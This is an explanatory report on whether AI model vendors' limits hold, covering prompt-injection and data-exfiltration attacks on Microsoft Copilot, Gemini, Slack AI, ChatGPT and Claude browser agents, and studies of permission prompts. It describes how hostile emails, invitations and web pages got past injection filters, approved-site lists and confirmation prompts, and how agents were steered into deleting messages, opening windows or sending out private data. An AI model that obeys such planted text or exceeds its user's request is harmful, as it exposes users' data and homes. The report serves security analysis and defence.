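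Willison (2026), in *ChatGPT Containers can now run bash, pip/npm install packages, and download files*, reported on 26 January that the same sandbox could now install software through an intermediary run by OpenAI, and that a separate tool could download files into it. When he tried to make that tool open an address he had made up, with data in it, the tool refused because the address had not appeared earlier in the conversation. He thought the arrangement was safe, but wondered whether it would withstand an experienced security researcher. The DNS channel was probably still open while he was testing, since OpenAI finished its fix 25 days after his report.

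Whether the 2023 promise holds now depends on which ChatGPT product a customer uses. *Understanding ChatGPT Work* (Willison, 2026) examines a product for longer tasks that OpenAI announced on 9 July. According to a summary by news.baeke.info (2026), Willison found that ChatGPT Work runs code with internet access, while the sandbox in ordinary ChatGPT still blocks outbound connections.

### Plugins become GPTs, then apps, then plugins again

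In November 2023, OpenAI introduced GPTs, customised versions of ChatGPT that anyone could build. It then closed the original plugins. Users could not start new plugin conversations from 19 March 2024, and existing ones ended on 9 April, according to *Plugin Store and New Chats With Plugins*, a notice on OpenAI's forum. In a statement quoted by KnowTechie, OpenAI said it closed plugins because users and builders had taken up GPTs, and did not mention security.

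With Actions, which connect GPTs to outside services, ChatGPT itself began asking users for confirmation, much as Rehberger had requested. A developer can mark an operation, such as booking and paying for a hotel room, as "consequential", and ChatGPT must then ask the user every time. OpenAI's *Production notes on GPT Actions* explains that ChatGPT treats unmarked GET requests as not consequential and all other unmarked operations as consequential. For operations that are not consequential, users also see an "always allow" button.

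This default has the same weakness as the GET claim of 2023. It makes sense for preventing unwanted purchases, but someone who clicks "always allow" on a harmless-looking search also approves future requests that could send private data to that service. Developers also do the marking themselves, so a careless one could mark a payment as not consequential.

The Expedia problem also persisted after the plugins were gone. In 2024, Rehberger's *Automatic Tool Invocation when Browsing with ChatGPT*, published on Embrace The Red, showed that a web page could trigger ChatGPT's built-in image generator without a request from the user. An unwanted picture does little harm, but this happened without the user installing anything or giving any outside company access.

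VentureBeat reported that OpenAI began accepting apps from outside developers in December 2025 and said it would review each one before listing it. The app directory became the plugin directory in July 2026, according to DragApp's *What Happened to ChatGPT Plugins*. A plugin is now a package that can combine written instructions, called skills, with connections to outside accounts. Zapier, whose 2023 plugin needed the extra confirmation, says it now offers a connection through MCP to more than 9,000 apps.

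The wording has also changed. ChatGPT "automatically uses your installed plugins when they're relevant to your request", according to OpenAI's *Plugins in ChatGPT*. Some plugins can also respond to events, such as a change to a document, once the user tells ChatGPT what to watch for. The new wording describes the product more accurately than the 2023 wording did, but it commits OpenAI to less. One question may trigger several plugins without the user naming any of them.

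Since June 2026, users have been able to choose how often connected apps ask for permission, according to OpenAI's *Plugin UI changelog*. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* lists four settings, though not every account offers all of them. Under the strictest, ChatGPT asks before it reads anything from an app. Under the next, it can read freely but asks before it makes changes. A third automatically approves actions OpenAI considers low-risk, and the loosest approves everything the app supports, which OpenAI says carries "elevated risk". ChatGPT may also refuse some requests. Only the strictest setting would reliably have interrupted the 2023 email theft at its first step, when ChatGPT read the message.

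OpenAI also now states that a plugin cannot use an app to reach content that the user's connection to the app does not permit. An outsider could test this claim. The Zapier plugin of May 2023 would have passed, because it read only email that its user had allowed it to read.

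## Do workplace assistants keep company data where vendors say it stays?

The problem behind the Zapier email theft is larger with workplace assistants, because one product can search an employee's mail, chats and files without a plugin. Between June 2025 and December 2026, security researchers published four named sets of flaws in Microsoft's Copilot products. Three of the four sets affected Microsoft 365 Copilot, the version companies buy for their staff.

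### What Microsoft says about Copilot

When an employee asks Copilot a question, it first searches Microsoft Graph, the service that connects a company's emails, chats and documents. It then sends the question and what it found to the language model. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation. Copilot can therefore answer from last week's emails, but the employee does not choose which emails the model receives.

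In 2024 Microsoft wrote that Copilot "only surfaces organizational data to which individual users have at least view permissions". It also advised customers to check those permissions. If someone had shared a salary folder with the whole firm by mistake, Copilot could quote from it to any employee who asked, and Microsoft's claim would still be true.

Microsoft 365 holds its customers' data in a part of Microsoft's cloud called the "service boundary". According to Microsoft's 2024 documentation, Copilot prompts, retrieved data and responses all stayed inside it, with two exceptions. Data might leave when a customer used plugins, and Microsoft told customers to read each plugin's privacy terms. Data might also leave when Copilot searched the web, because Copilot wrote a short query and sent it to Bing.

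In Microsoft's example, an employee asks Copilot for a report on Fabrikam, a fictional company the employer may buy. Bing receives the queries "Fabrikam strategy" and "Fabrikam financials", but not the employee's name or any mention of an acquisition. The employee can see the queries, and an administrator can block web access altogether. Microsoft also warned that its usual data protection terms did not apply to Bing. A customer who read this would know how data could leave when the product was working properly. But Microsoft states the boundary claim without those exceptions in its guide to Copilot's architecture.

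A third claim covers the code interpreter, which lets Copilot write and run programs to analyse data. Each session runs in a new virtual machine, a simulated computer that the system deletes afterwards. Microsoft writes that these machines "don't allow any inbound or outbound traffic" and that this "prevents the exfiltration of data". This claim is the easiest of the three to test, because a single successful connection to an outside server would disprove it.

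### EchoLeak

In June 2025 researchers at Aim Security, a company that sells protection for AI products, published an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot called EchoLeak. The attacker only had to send the victim an email, from any address. It stayed in the mailbox until the victim asked Copilot about a subject the email appeared to cover. Copilot then retrieved the email along with documents from the victim's company, and the model followed the instructions in the email.

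The team's head, Ravia (2025), called EchoLeak "zero-click" in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* because the victim did not have to open the email or follow a link. The victim did have to use Copilot, but only as part of their normal work. Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* reported the team's claim that this was the first zero-click flaw found in an AI product.

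Microsoft had put several controls in the way, and the researchers got past each of them:

- **The injection filter.** A classifier was supposed to stop prompt injections before they reached the model. The email read like instructions to a human colleague and never mentioned AI, so the classifier let it through.
- **The link filter.** Copilot removed links to outside sites from its replies, but it did not recognise some less common ways of writing them.
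- **The list of image sites.** The victim's browser would load images only from sites that Microsoft had approved. The list included Microsoft Teams, and one Teams service would fetch any address it was given. The browser contacted Microsoft, and Microsoft contacted the attacker.

The last two were ordinary software that did not depend on the model's judgement, and they failed because their rules were incomplete. The Teams service had much the same effect as the forwarding sites that had discouraged OpenAI from using an approved list.

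The attack could leak anything in the model's input, including the chat history and whatever Copilot had just retrieved. That is less than the whole mailbox, but it likely includes whatever the employee was working on. The email could also stop Copilot from citing it as a source, which removed the clue a victim was most likely to notice. Ravia's team knew of no administrator setting that would have prevented the attack. Microsoft fixed the flaw before the team published its findings and told the team that no customers were affected.

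### Who may read and where data may go

Ravia proposed the term "LLM scope violation" for what the email did. The violation occurs when instructions from an untrusted source make a large language model (LLM) use trusted data without the user's explicit consent. "Scope" here means the information that the untrusted text should be able to reach. In his view, an email from outside a company should have no influence over its internal documents. He compared the email to a program with few privileges that gets a more privileged program to open files for it, which is another example of the confused deputy problem.

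He argued that a narrower name would help engineers build narrower defences. Programmers found good protection against stack overflows, a kind of memory error, after they had separated them from the larger family of buffer overflows. The comparison is optimistic, because a stack overflow has a precise technical signature, whereas an assistant often has to combine outside text with inside data for legitimate reasons. If a customer emails to ask when an order will arrive, the employee wants Copilot to read the email and then look up the order. This differs from a scope violation only because the employee wants it, and the software has to infer that. Aim also sold a product to detect these violations, so it had a commercial interest in the term.

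Microsoft's data claim remained true despite EchoLeak, because Copilot read only what the victim was allowed to read, as the summariser did with the manager's mailbox, and the claim does not limit where a copy may go. Copilot's support for multifactor authentication, which requires extra proof of identity at login, could not help because the real employee had logged in.

Only the destination claim failed. A customer told that data "stays within" a boundary would reasonably expect it not to reach a stranger's server, and neither of the stated exceptions covered images. Microsoft could defend the claim as meaning only that Microsoft itself does not choose to process prompts or files elsewhere. The 2024 wording gives this reading some support, since it goes on to explain which AI service handles the requests.

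Slack told customers that its AI features used only data the user could already see, and that customer data never left Slack. In August 2024 the security company PromptArmor showed that someone in a company's Slack workspace could steal a password-like key from a private channel by posting instructions for Slack AI in a public one. When a colleague asked about the key, Slack AI could retrieve those instructions and produce a link with the key in its address. Clicking the link sent the key to the attacker.

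Slack first replied that every member could search public channels by design. That was correct about permissions, but the complaint was that a private key could leak. Slack then deployed a patch and said it had no evidence of unauthorised access to customer data.

### SearchLeak

A year after EchoLeak, researchers at the data security company Varonis found another way into Microsoft 365 Copilot. Their *SearchLeak* (2026), published on 15 June, describes a one-click attack that could expose emails, login codes, meeting details and private files.

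The victim clicked a link to a genuine Microsoft address that contained a search query, and Copilot treated the query's text as a request. ThaiCERT's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Could Allow Data Theft Through a Link Click* explains that Copilot would then look for data the user was authorised to access and put it into outgoing requests. The data claim again held, since the user was authorised to access that data.

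The attacker's text arrived where the user's own question would normally be, so training the model to prioritize its user's instructions over a web page's would probably have done little to stop the attack.

A timing flaw let formatting code into Copilot's page. The code requested an image from Bing, and Bing's server sent the stolen data out by fetching an address that contained it. The Next Web pointed out that a filter checking a site's reputation would pass a link to microsoft.com, and that a list of approved sites that included Bing would allow the image request. Both controls trust well-known sites, and the attack used only those until Bing fetched the final address.

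Microsoft fixed SearchLeak on its own servers in early June and said it had no evidence of malicious use. Varonis advised companies to watch for odd Copilot search links and to reduce what Copilot could index. Tighter permissions would not have stopped the leak, but they would have limited what an attacker could take.

### CoSnitch

Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026), published on 18 August, describes a second attack, this time on Copilot Personal, the consumer assistant. According to UNU, the United Nations University, the attack did not affect the enterprise product, so it isn't evidence against Microsoft's claims about workplace data. However, an employee who pasted a contract into the personal assistant would have been exposed.

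CoSnitch also began with a malicious link and silently sent data out after one click. A related weakness involved Copilot's memory, the notes it keeps about a user between conversations. UNU reports that when a user asked for a summary of a hostile page, text hidden in the page could add instructions to those notes. The instructions remained after the user changed passwords or devices, and could steer later answers or make a security warning look harmless. The user had to inspect and reset the memory to remove them.

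TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions* reports that the researchers learned about the weaknesses largely by questioning Copilot. Varonis calls this "meta-hacking".

Varonis had reported the flaw in December 2025, so Microsoft took about eight months to fix it. Microsoft classed it as command injection, meaning the software failed to stop outside text from acting as a command. Microsoft Security Response Center's *Microsoft Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability*, the official notice, records no exploitation. It credits three people with the discovery, including one at Varonis and one at Microsoft. If they found the flaw independently, an attacker could also have found it during those months.

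### ReLeak

On 3 December 2026, *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) announced three more zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot by the EchoLeak team, which by then belonged to Cato Networks, the company that had bought Aim Security. Like EchoLeak, all three attacks enter through an unopened email that Copilot retrieves while answering an ordinary question. *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Microsoft's injection filters stopped none of them.

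The attacks differed in how the data got out. The table sets them beside the two earlier attacks on the same product.

| Attack | Outbound channel | Control on that channel that failed | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Image address, passed on by Teams | Link filter and list of image sites | By June 2025 |
| SearchLeak | Image address, passed on by Bing | List of image sites | June 2026 |
| ReLeak: code | Direct connection from the code interpreter | Network block on the virtual machine | 17 September 2026 |
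| ReLeak: files | Link inside a document that Copilot saved | None reported | 11 November 2026 |
| ReLeak: images | Image address, passed on by Bing | None reported | 15 November 2026 |

The image attack resembled SearchLeak but didn't need a click. Bing's servers again acted as the intermediary, according to Antipov's (2026) Russian news report *Письмо даже не нужно открывать* ("You don't even have to open the email"). Microsoft had fixed SearchLeak in June, but the fix apparently left a similar path to Bing open.

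The file attack was new. Copilot can save its work as a Word, Excel, PowerPoint or PDF document, and Microsoft's storage services process new files in the background. If a document contained a link with private data in its address, that processing requested the link and sent the data out. In the researchers' tests, this happened one to eight minutes after the conversation ended, without anyone opening the document. Because the request came from Microsoft's servers, a company watching its own network would probably have seen nothing unusual.

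An approval prompt before each web request might have interrupted some of the earlier attacks. It would have been less likely to stop this one, because the only visible action was saving a file, and few people would think of saving a file in the company's own storage as sending it anywhere.

The code attack contradicted Microsoft's most specific promise, that the code interpreter had no outbound traffic at all. Antipov reports that Cato's researchers broke the interpreter's network isolation and sent data directly to an outside server. Faisal gives the same account. AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026), which summarises reporting by the security news site BleepingComputer, also concludes that the documented block on outbound traffic did not hold. Microsoft's claim was therefore false until 17 September, though it is unknown how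 long it had been false.

Microsoft's other protections for the code interpreter would not have made up for this. Deleting the virtual machine after each session prevents data from lingering there, but the data has already left by then. Real-time scanning for malicious code might have caught the attack, but evidently didn't. Like OpenAI, whose sandbox had failed in a similar way through website name lookups, Microsoft had the right kind of control but missed a route through it.

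The code interpreter is also available to custom agents that companies build with Microsoft's Agent Builder and Copilot Studio. Antipov cautions that nobody has confirmed whether the flaw affected those agents.

Cato reported the three flaws between 29 July and 20 August. Microsoft fixed the code interpreter within about seven weeks of the first report, but took at least twelve weeks to fix the image problem. Cato's researchers used AI agents to write test cases, study Copilot's refusals and adjust the next attempt. If agents make such flaws easier to find, leaving one open for twelve weeks is riskier.

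Faisal quotes Cato's conclusion that "too little progress has been made" since EchoLeak. Cato sells AI security products and benefits from saying so, but the same kind of email did work more than a year later. Microsoft had closed the channels researchers showed it, while Copilot had gained the abilities to save files and run code, each of which opened another channel.

### How serious were the flaws?

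Published severity scores are a poor guide because the sources disagree and sometimes mix two scales. Most use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which runs from 0 to 10 and combines answers to set questions, such as whether the attacker needs an account and whether the victim must act.

SearchLeak's severity ratings vary the most. Expert Insights' *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Let One Click Exfiltrate Emails* (2026) reports that Varonis called it critical while Microsoft scored it 6.5, or medium. The US government's National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5 because its assessors judged that the victim did not have to do anything. That is hard to reconcile with Varonis' description of a one-click attack, so Microsoft's answer on whether the victim had to act looks better. TechRadar's *Microsoft 365 Copilot can be turned into a one-click data theft tool* printed "10/10", which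 matches neither score, and urged readers to patch, although there was nothing for customers to install.

Microsoft gave CoSnitch a CVSS score of 8.8, well above SearchLeak's, even though SearchLeak could reach company mail and both needed a click. The scores differ because Microsoft rated CoSnitch as severely affecting data integrity and service availability as well as confidentiality. If only confidentiality were affected, the CVSS formula would give 6.5. CVSS classes 8.8 as "high", but Microsoft also labelled the flaw "Critical" on its own scale, and UNU combined the two as "8.8 (Critical)".

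Antipov reports an initial score of 7.4 for ReLeak's code attack, later raised to 8.6. He could not confirm any public scores for the other two when the research appeared. These scores don't measure how much a company would lose, which depends on what its employees can open.

Nobody has reported a real theft through any of the four. Microsoft's statements on this deserve some weight because the data often passed through its own servers, and it can search their records. But outsiders can't check those records, and EchoLeak could hide its source from the victim. For ReLeak, the statement comes from Cato, which said on 3 December that it knew of no affected customers or real attacks, but Cato can see much less of what happened on Microsoft's servers than Microsoft can.

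Microsoft Security Response Center's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), published on 7 May, concerns a flaw that is separate from the named attacks and has no nickname.

### Settings that customers relied on

Companies can restrict these assistants further through their own settings, but the wording of those settings also matters. In Rovo, the assistant in Atlassian's workplace software, an administrator could turn off web search, but this left in place a separate tool that opened web addresses. The gap became known in August 2026.

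The setting worked as named, but an administrator who used it to keep company data off the web would have closed one outbound channel and left another open. People think of searching the web and opening a web page as parts of one activity, but they were separate tools in the software, and the setting controlled only one of them.

Copilot broke a different kind of limit in early 2026, with no attacker involved. A company can label an email confidential and set a policy that keeps Copilot from processing it. In January, Microsoft found that Copilot Chat was summarising such emails anyway if they were in the user's Sent Items or Drafts folder. Microsoft blamed an error in its code and began to roll out a fix in February.

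Microsoft replied that the bug had not given anyone access to information they weren't already authorised to see, but acknowledged that Copilot should have excluded the protected emails. The first statement repeats the data claim and was accurate, since the users had mostly written these emails themselves. But a company that applies such a policy wants to keep Copilot away from a document even when the employee is allowed to open it, which the data claim does not cover. It might worry, for example, that a summary will lose the confidential label when pasted into another file. An administrator could have caught the bug by labelling a test email and asking Copilot about it, provided the email was in one of the two affected folders.

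## Do limits hold when assistants browse and act for the user?

Copilot's victims were mostly asking questions about their own files. Other assistants, sold largely to consumers, click buttons on websites, send messages and switch on the heating. Their vendors usually state what the assistant may use and promise that it will ask before doing anything serious. That promise matters a lot because an assistant that can use most websites, or most devices in a house, has few other limits.

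### Gemini and the calendar invitation

In late 2024 Google began letting its Gemini phone app control smart-home devices. At launch, Google described the controls as "for convenience only, not safety- or security-critical purposes" and said the feature "can't perform some actions on security devices", such as gates, cameras, locks, doors and garage doors (quoted in Willison, 2024). Gemini could operate lights, heating, window coverings and televisions. Willison thought Google had considered prompt injection "at least a bit".

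In August 2025, *Invitation Is All You Need!* (Nassi, Cohen and Yair) showed that an attacker could reach those controls by sending a calendar invitation. Instructions in the invitation had no effect until the user asked Gemini about upcoming meetings. Gemini then read them along with the real appointments and followed them. The researchers demonstrated 14 attacks on their own accounts, using invitations, emails or shared documents. In some of them, Gemini deleted calendar events, turned on a boiler, opened the windows of a flat or started a Zoom call that streamed video of the user.

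Google's examples of security devices did not include windows, so the exclusion may have held exactly as written. Nassi and colleagues still rated the window attack as severe because a burglar could climb in.

In one study, researchers rated 73% of the threats they analysed as high to critical. They combined a likelihood score with an impact score based on the worst of four kinds of harm, which pushes ratings up. The figure also doesn't show how often the attacks work. More worryingly, an attacker needed only the victim's email address and some plainly worded text.

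Nassi and colleagues reported their attacks to Google in February 2025. In June, Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025) named calendar invites as a possible source of hostile instructions and listed five defences, including a "user confirmation framework". Nassi and colleagues wrote that these defences had been missing or ineffective during their tests. Google told them that it had since deployed "enhanced user confirmations for sensitive actions", stricter handling of web addresses and better detection. Google also called their techniques "theoretical", although they had recorded the attacks on video.

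### A "yes" to the wrong question

SafeBreach, the security company where Yair worked, then tested the new defences. The hostile text now arrived in a message notification, such as one from WhatsApp or SMS, and took effect when the user asked Gemini's voice assistant to read out new messages. SafeBreach reported the flaw to Google in August 2025, Google confirmed a fix that November, and SafeBreach published the attack in *Gemini's Secret Affair* in June 2026.

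Some of Google's fixes held. Text in a message could no longer make Gemini start an unrelated tool immediately. Gemini also refused every time a message told it to wait and act once the user said something like "thanks". SafeBreach's researcher inferred that a bare "yes" would now trigger a powerful tool only if Gemini had just asked a matching question.

This is a sensible test of consent, but the hostile message could influence the question because Gemini's model wrote it. The researcher got Gemini to put a question about opening the window into the conversation while the user understood a different, harmless one. When the user said yes, Gemini opened the window. The same method let the researcher plant a false fact in Gemini's long-term memory and schedule a daily task that read the user's messages, neither of which the earlier invitation attacks had achieved.

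Google had also begun to check web addresses against its database of unsafe sites. The researcher got past this check with a reputable site set up to forward the phone to a Zoom call. Forwarding had similarly undermined the lists of approved sites for ChatGPT and Copilot.

Google's remedy was a better classifier for hostile text. TechBriefly (2026) reported in January that another company, Miggo, had got past Google's detection with a calendar invitation whose instructions looked safe. When the user asked about their schedule, Gemini created a new event and wrote a summary of private meetings into its description, which the attacker could read in many workplaces. The data left through the calendar, which Gemini needs for ordinary work. Google patched this flaw as well.

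### Assistants in the browser

Anthropic began testing a Claude extension for the Chrome browser in August 2025 with 1,000 subscribers. According to Anthropic's *Piloting Claude in Chrome* (2025), users could grant or revoke access to each website, and Claude would ask "before taking high-risk actions like publishing, purchasing, or sharing personal data". Anthropic also blocked financial, adult and piracy sites. It reported that in its own tests, a fake security email got Claude to delete the user's messages without asking. Anthropic said its new defences stopped that attack.

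In July 2026 The Hacker News (2026) reported that the company Manifold Security had found a flaw in the extension. The extension has nine built-in tasks, three of which read the user's Gmail, latest Google Doc or calendar. A click on Claude's website starts a task, but the extension did not check that a person had made the click, so another extension with access to that website could fake the click.

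The approval prompt held in the default mode, and the user had to accept it before Claude read anything. If the user had turned the prompt off by switching on "Act without asking", the task ran silently. Manifold scored the flaw 7.7 out of 10 in the default mode and 9.6 with "Act without asking" on.

Anthropic had limited outside callers to the nine tasks after another company, LayerX, showed in April that an extension with no special permissions could give Claude any instruction. Manifold reported the remaining gap on 21 May. Anthropic closed the report because it was already tracking the underlying problem, which it said "remains open pending a complete fix". The Hacker News examined the 7 July version and found the gap still there.

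The problem was wider than Claude. In September 2026 researchers published BragJack, an attack in which a malicious extension manipulates a browser's AI assistant. *BragJack Shows How Malicious Extensions Can Hijack AI Browser Agents* (Ofonagoro, 2026) lists Chrome, Edge, Opera Neon, Perplexity's Comet and Claude in Chrome as affected. *One Extension Could Hijack AI Assistants* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that some of the demonstrations could reach files, sensors and browser data. The victim has to install the extension first, which rules out many attacks. But checking which websites an assistant may visit gives a user no reason to think that a different extension could control it.

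OpenAI makes similar promises about ChatGPT agent, which carries out tasks on websites, and about Atlas, its browser. In November 2025 OpenAI wrote that the agent "asks for confirmation prior to taking sensitive steps such as completing a purchase". On sensitive sites, such as a bank's, "Watch Mode" pauses the agent if the user moves to another tab. Users can also start tasks logged out. This is the strongest of these limits because the agent cannot misuse an account it has no access to.

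The flaw reported in July 2026 was elsewhere in ChatGPT, in the tool that companies use to build agents for their staff. According to *Experts warn ChatGPT's Workspace Agent Builder can be hijacked* (Fadilpašić, 2026), one phishing link could have let an attacker hijack the tool and create malicious agents. A promise to confirm purchases does not cover creating a new agent.

Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for longer tasks, can work with the user's files. In January 2026 PromptArmor, the company behind the Slack finding, reported that a hostile document could make Cowork send those files to an attacker's Anthropic account, because Anthropic's own domain was on Cowork's approved list. Approving a domain restricts which company's servers can receive the data, but not which of that company's customers can collect it.

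### What an approval prompt promises

The assurance that an assistant "asks first" is a scope claim that depends on its confirmation prompts. The software has to show one before every action of the relevant kind, the prompt has to describe the action accurately, and the user, not someone else, has to read it and decide.

Under those conditions, a confirmation prompt can stop an unwanted purchase or an email to a stranger, because people recognise both as serious. It is much less effective when data leaves through an action that looks routine, as when Copilot saved a document or Gemini added an event to a calendar.

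Vendors also choose which actions count as serious. OpenAI advises people to check that any information being shared "is appropriate to share in that context". This is good advice when a prompt appears, but it cannot help with web requests that the vendor decided don't need one.

### Approval by habit

Much of the data on how people answer permission prompts comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. It asked by default before it ran commands or changed files, until Anthropic began to change that default in August 2026. Users approved 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the commands were presumably harmless, so the figure doesn't prove carelessness. Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval, which suggests they read a plan more closely than a single command.

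Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, one prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

Anthropic published these figures to justify replacing most prompts with an automatic check, which it said blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers had no code of their own to lose, so they may have been less careful than developers at work. Those who had reached 50 prompts may also have been the quickest to click. Even if real users caught three times as many dangerous commands, they would still miss more than half.

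Many people stop answering permission prompts altogether. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips them. The Decoder, citing earlier Anthropic data, reports that new users fully auto-approve about 20% of sessions and that people grant more freedom as they gain experience. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of 290 reports of agents damaging files, found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of the cases. In 80, the user had approved actions automatically, often to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt was uninformative, typically because it showed a command but not its effect on the user's files.

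Clearer wording does not solve the problem. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested 113 people who did not work in software. Each supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions described in plain language, seven of which went beyond the user's request. One group approved actions one at a time. For a second group, a model let some actions through and asked about the rest. The third group first set rules (allow, ask or never) for spending, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information.

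| Who decides | Prompts per person | Out-of-task actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| User, for every action | 18.0 | 59.6% |
| Model, which passes some to the user | 10.0 | 53.9% |
| User, through rules set in advance | 10.9 | 39.6% |

The people who wrote their own rules did worst. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed the decision, and then approved two-thirds of the out-of-task actions they were asked about. Setting the rules may have made them feel they had already been careful, but Yan compared whole designs and could not isolate a cause. The difference between this group and the one that approved every action was statistically reliable, but the difference from the model-assisted group was not after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

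Some of these approvals were reasonable. Of the people who saw every prompt, 88% let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which many travellers would welcome, and only 21% let it announce publicly that they were away. But 35% let it read their private messages, and 35% let it permanently delete an old work timesheet. Nothing real was at stake, so people might be stricter with their own accounts. Participants in all three groups reported feeling highly in control.

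### Who writes the question, and who answers it

If the model writes the text of a confirmation prompt, an attacker who influences the model may influence that text too. A request to send a file to an outsider could then appear as a request to save a backup. The notification attack on Gemini was a variation that used the model's own question to turn the user's "yes" into permission for something else.

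Ordinary software can write the prompt instead, by copying the recipient, the amount or the command from the tool call. The text is then accurate but can be hard to understand. For example, a prompt to run a setup script looks routine but doesn't show what the script contains, a problem that *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* describes. This works best for simple actions such as a payment, where a few fields contain nearly everything the user needs to know. For a long script, the user has to trust either a summary or the script itself.

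A permission prompt also fails if something other than the user can answer it. Claude Dispatch let people send work from a phone or browser to the Claude app on their computer, which can run commands. In November 2026, Weizman's *ThisBash Escape* showed that a browser extension able to control Claude's website could use Dispatch to run code on that computer, or on another one signed in to the same account. The Hacker News' *Malicious Browser Extensions Could Use Claude Dispatch to Run Code* (2026) reports that the extension could also approve the permission prompts. Careful wording would not have prevented this, because the user would not have been answering them.

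Anthropic is retiring Dispatch. Weizman argues that this won't fix the underlying problem, because other features, including Cowork sessions, also let a web page direct an agent on the user's machine. His company, Forever Security, has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but Anthropic advertises that users can start a Cowork task in a browser tab and finish it in the desktop app. Zapier's 2023 confirmation step was stronger in this respect because it took place on Zapier's own website, though it would not stop an extension that could also control that site.

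### Limits added later

As evidence accumulated that users approve requests out of habit, Anthropic moved away from asking for approval at each step. It let Claude act without step-by-step approval when the Chrome extension went from beta to general release in August 2026. A classifier now compares each action with the user's original request and blocks those that don't match, according to Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available*. Users can switch back to manual approval. In October Anthropic announced that a similar check would become the default in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans.

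The promise to ask has become narrower as a result. In 2025 Anthropic said Claude would ask before actions such as publishing, purchasing and sharing personal data. Anthropic's *The Claude in Chrome side panel is now Claude Cowork* says Claude "still asks before certain irreversible or costly actions", and gives making a purchase and sharing personal data as examples. When automatic approval is on, the classifier decides whether Claude can submit a form or send a message. This may well be safer if prompts catch as little as Anthropic's experiment suggests, but it is harder for customers to check. Anyone can see whether a prompt appeared, while nobody outside Anthropic can easily tell how the classifier will judge a particular message.

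Limits on which sites an agent may use are easier to check. Since December 2025, companies have been able to set a list of approved or forbidden sites for the Chrome extension. Where an organisation has enabled Claude's settings for HIPAA, the US health privacy law, the extension is off by default. Anthropic says that even after an administrator turns it on, it cannot open any site until the administrator allows one.

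Google set a limit of this kind for its Chrome agent in December 2025, restricting it to sites related to the user's task. The agent can only read some of those sites, but can click or type on others. This should make it harder for a hostile recipe page to send the agent to the user's bank. It would do less against an attack like Miggo's, where the data never had to leave the service the user had asked about. BragJack affected Chrome, but it used a malicious extension, which works from inside the browser, so it is weak evidence on whether a hostile web page could break the site restriction.

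### From promises to warnings

Vendors never quite denied the risk, but the balance between reassurance and warning changed. OpenAI's 2023 plugin announcement called plugin actions safe, though it included a warning. Two days before the Claude pilot, Willison wrote that he expected the whole idea of an agent in a browser extension to be "fatally flawed". Willison (2025) then credited Anthropic with devoting most of its launch post to security risks. Anthropic also reported that 11.2% of test attacks still succeeded with its defences on.

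In November 2025, Anthropic said that browsing increases the risk of prompt injection because any page or advertisement may carry hostile instructions and a browser agent can take so many actions. OpenAI called prompt injection "a frontier, challenging research problem" the same month. Google, which had presented its five layers of defense in June 2025, later wrote that prompt injection is not a problem "you 'solve' and move on".

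These warnings are more accurate than the word "safe" was, but no finding could contradict them. Anthropic wrote that its measures for Cowork in the browser "cannot eliminate" the risk, which will still be true after the next successful attack. The warnings also leave more of the work of avoiding attacks to the user. In 2025, Anthropic told its pilot users to keep Claude away from sites involving financial, legal or medical information. A year later, its launch post for Cowork in the browser recommended "starting on sites you trust". That advice would not have helped the Gemini users whose trusted calendar contained a stranger's invitation.

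## Do plugins and skills do only what their descriptions say?

Most scope claims about an assistant come from the company that sells it. When a user adds a plugin, another publisher adds its own claims, and the model uses them to select its actions. Researchers have compared thousands of these descriptions with the software behind them. Their totals often combine three faults: descriptions that are vague or wrong, plugins that take more access than a task needs, and plugins built to steal.

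### What a plugin declares

Developers described each of the original ChatGPT plugins in a short file called a manifest. *LLM Platform Security*, by Iqbal, Kohno and Roesner, reproduces the manifest for the travel site Kayak. The file gives two versions of the plugin's name and description, one for people and one for the model. It also states how users log in and links to legal terms and an interface specification. The specification lists each operation the plugin offers, such as a flight search, and the data the model should send with it. If a plugin needed to use someone's account on another service, its developer could also list the permissions it would request.

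Kayak used the same wording for both descriptions, but the format allowed a developer to tell the user one thing and the model another.

Later formats have similar parts. An MCP server (a program that offers tools through the Model Context Protocol) gives the model each tool's name, a description and the form a request must take. A skill contains a short description, a file of instructions and sometimes scripts. The agent uses the description to choose a skill, then loads the instructions and runs any scripts they call for.

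The model normally cannot see the code of a plugin or MCP tool. If the publisher describes a tool as a weather lookup, the model has no other information about what the tool does.

### A description is also an instruction

The description is part of the same text as the user's request, so it can change the assistant's behaviour as well as inform it. AMZPRO, a ChatGPT plugin for writing Amazon product listings, had a description that included an instruction to always reply in English. Iqbal and colleagues enabled the plugin but never used it, and ChatGPT still answered in English for the rest of the session, even when they wrote in another language. The instruction may have made sense for Amazon listings, but nothing limited it to them.

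A description can also have this effect without containing an instruction. Lexi Shopper, a plugin that recommends Amazon products, had the word "Amazon" in its description. When the researchers asked ChatGPT for shoes from Amazon and told it not to use any third-party service, it called Lexi Shopper anyway.

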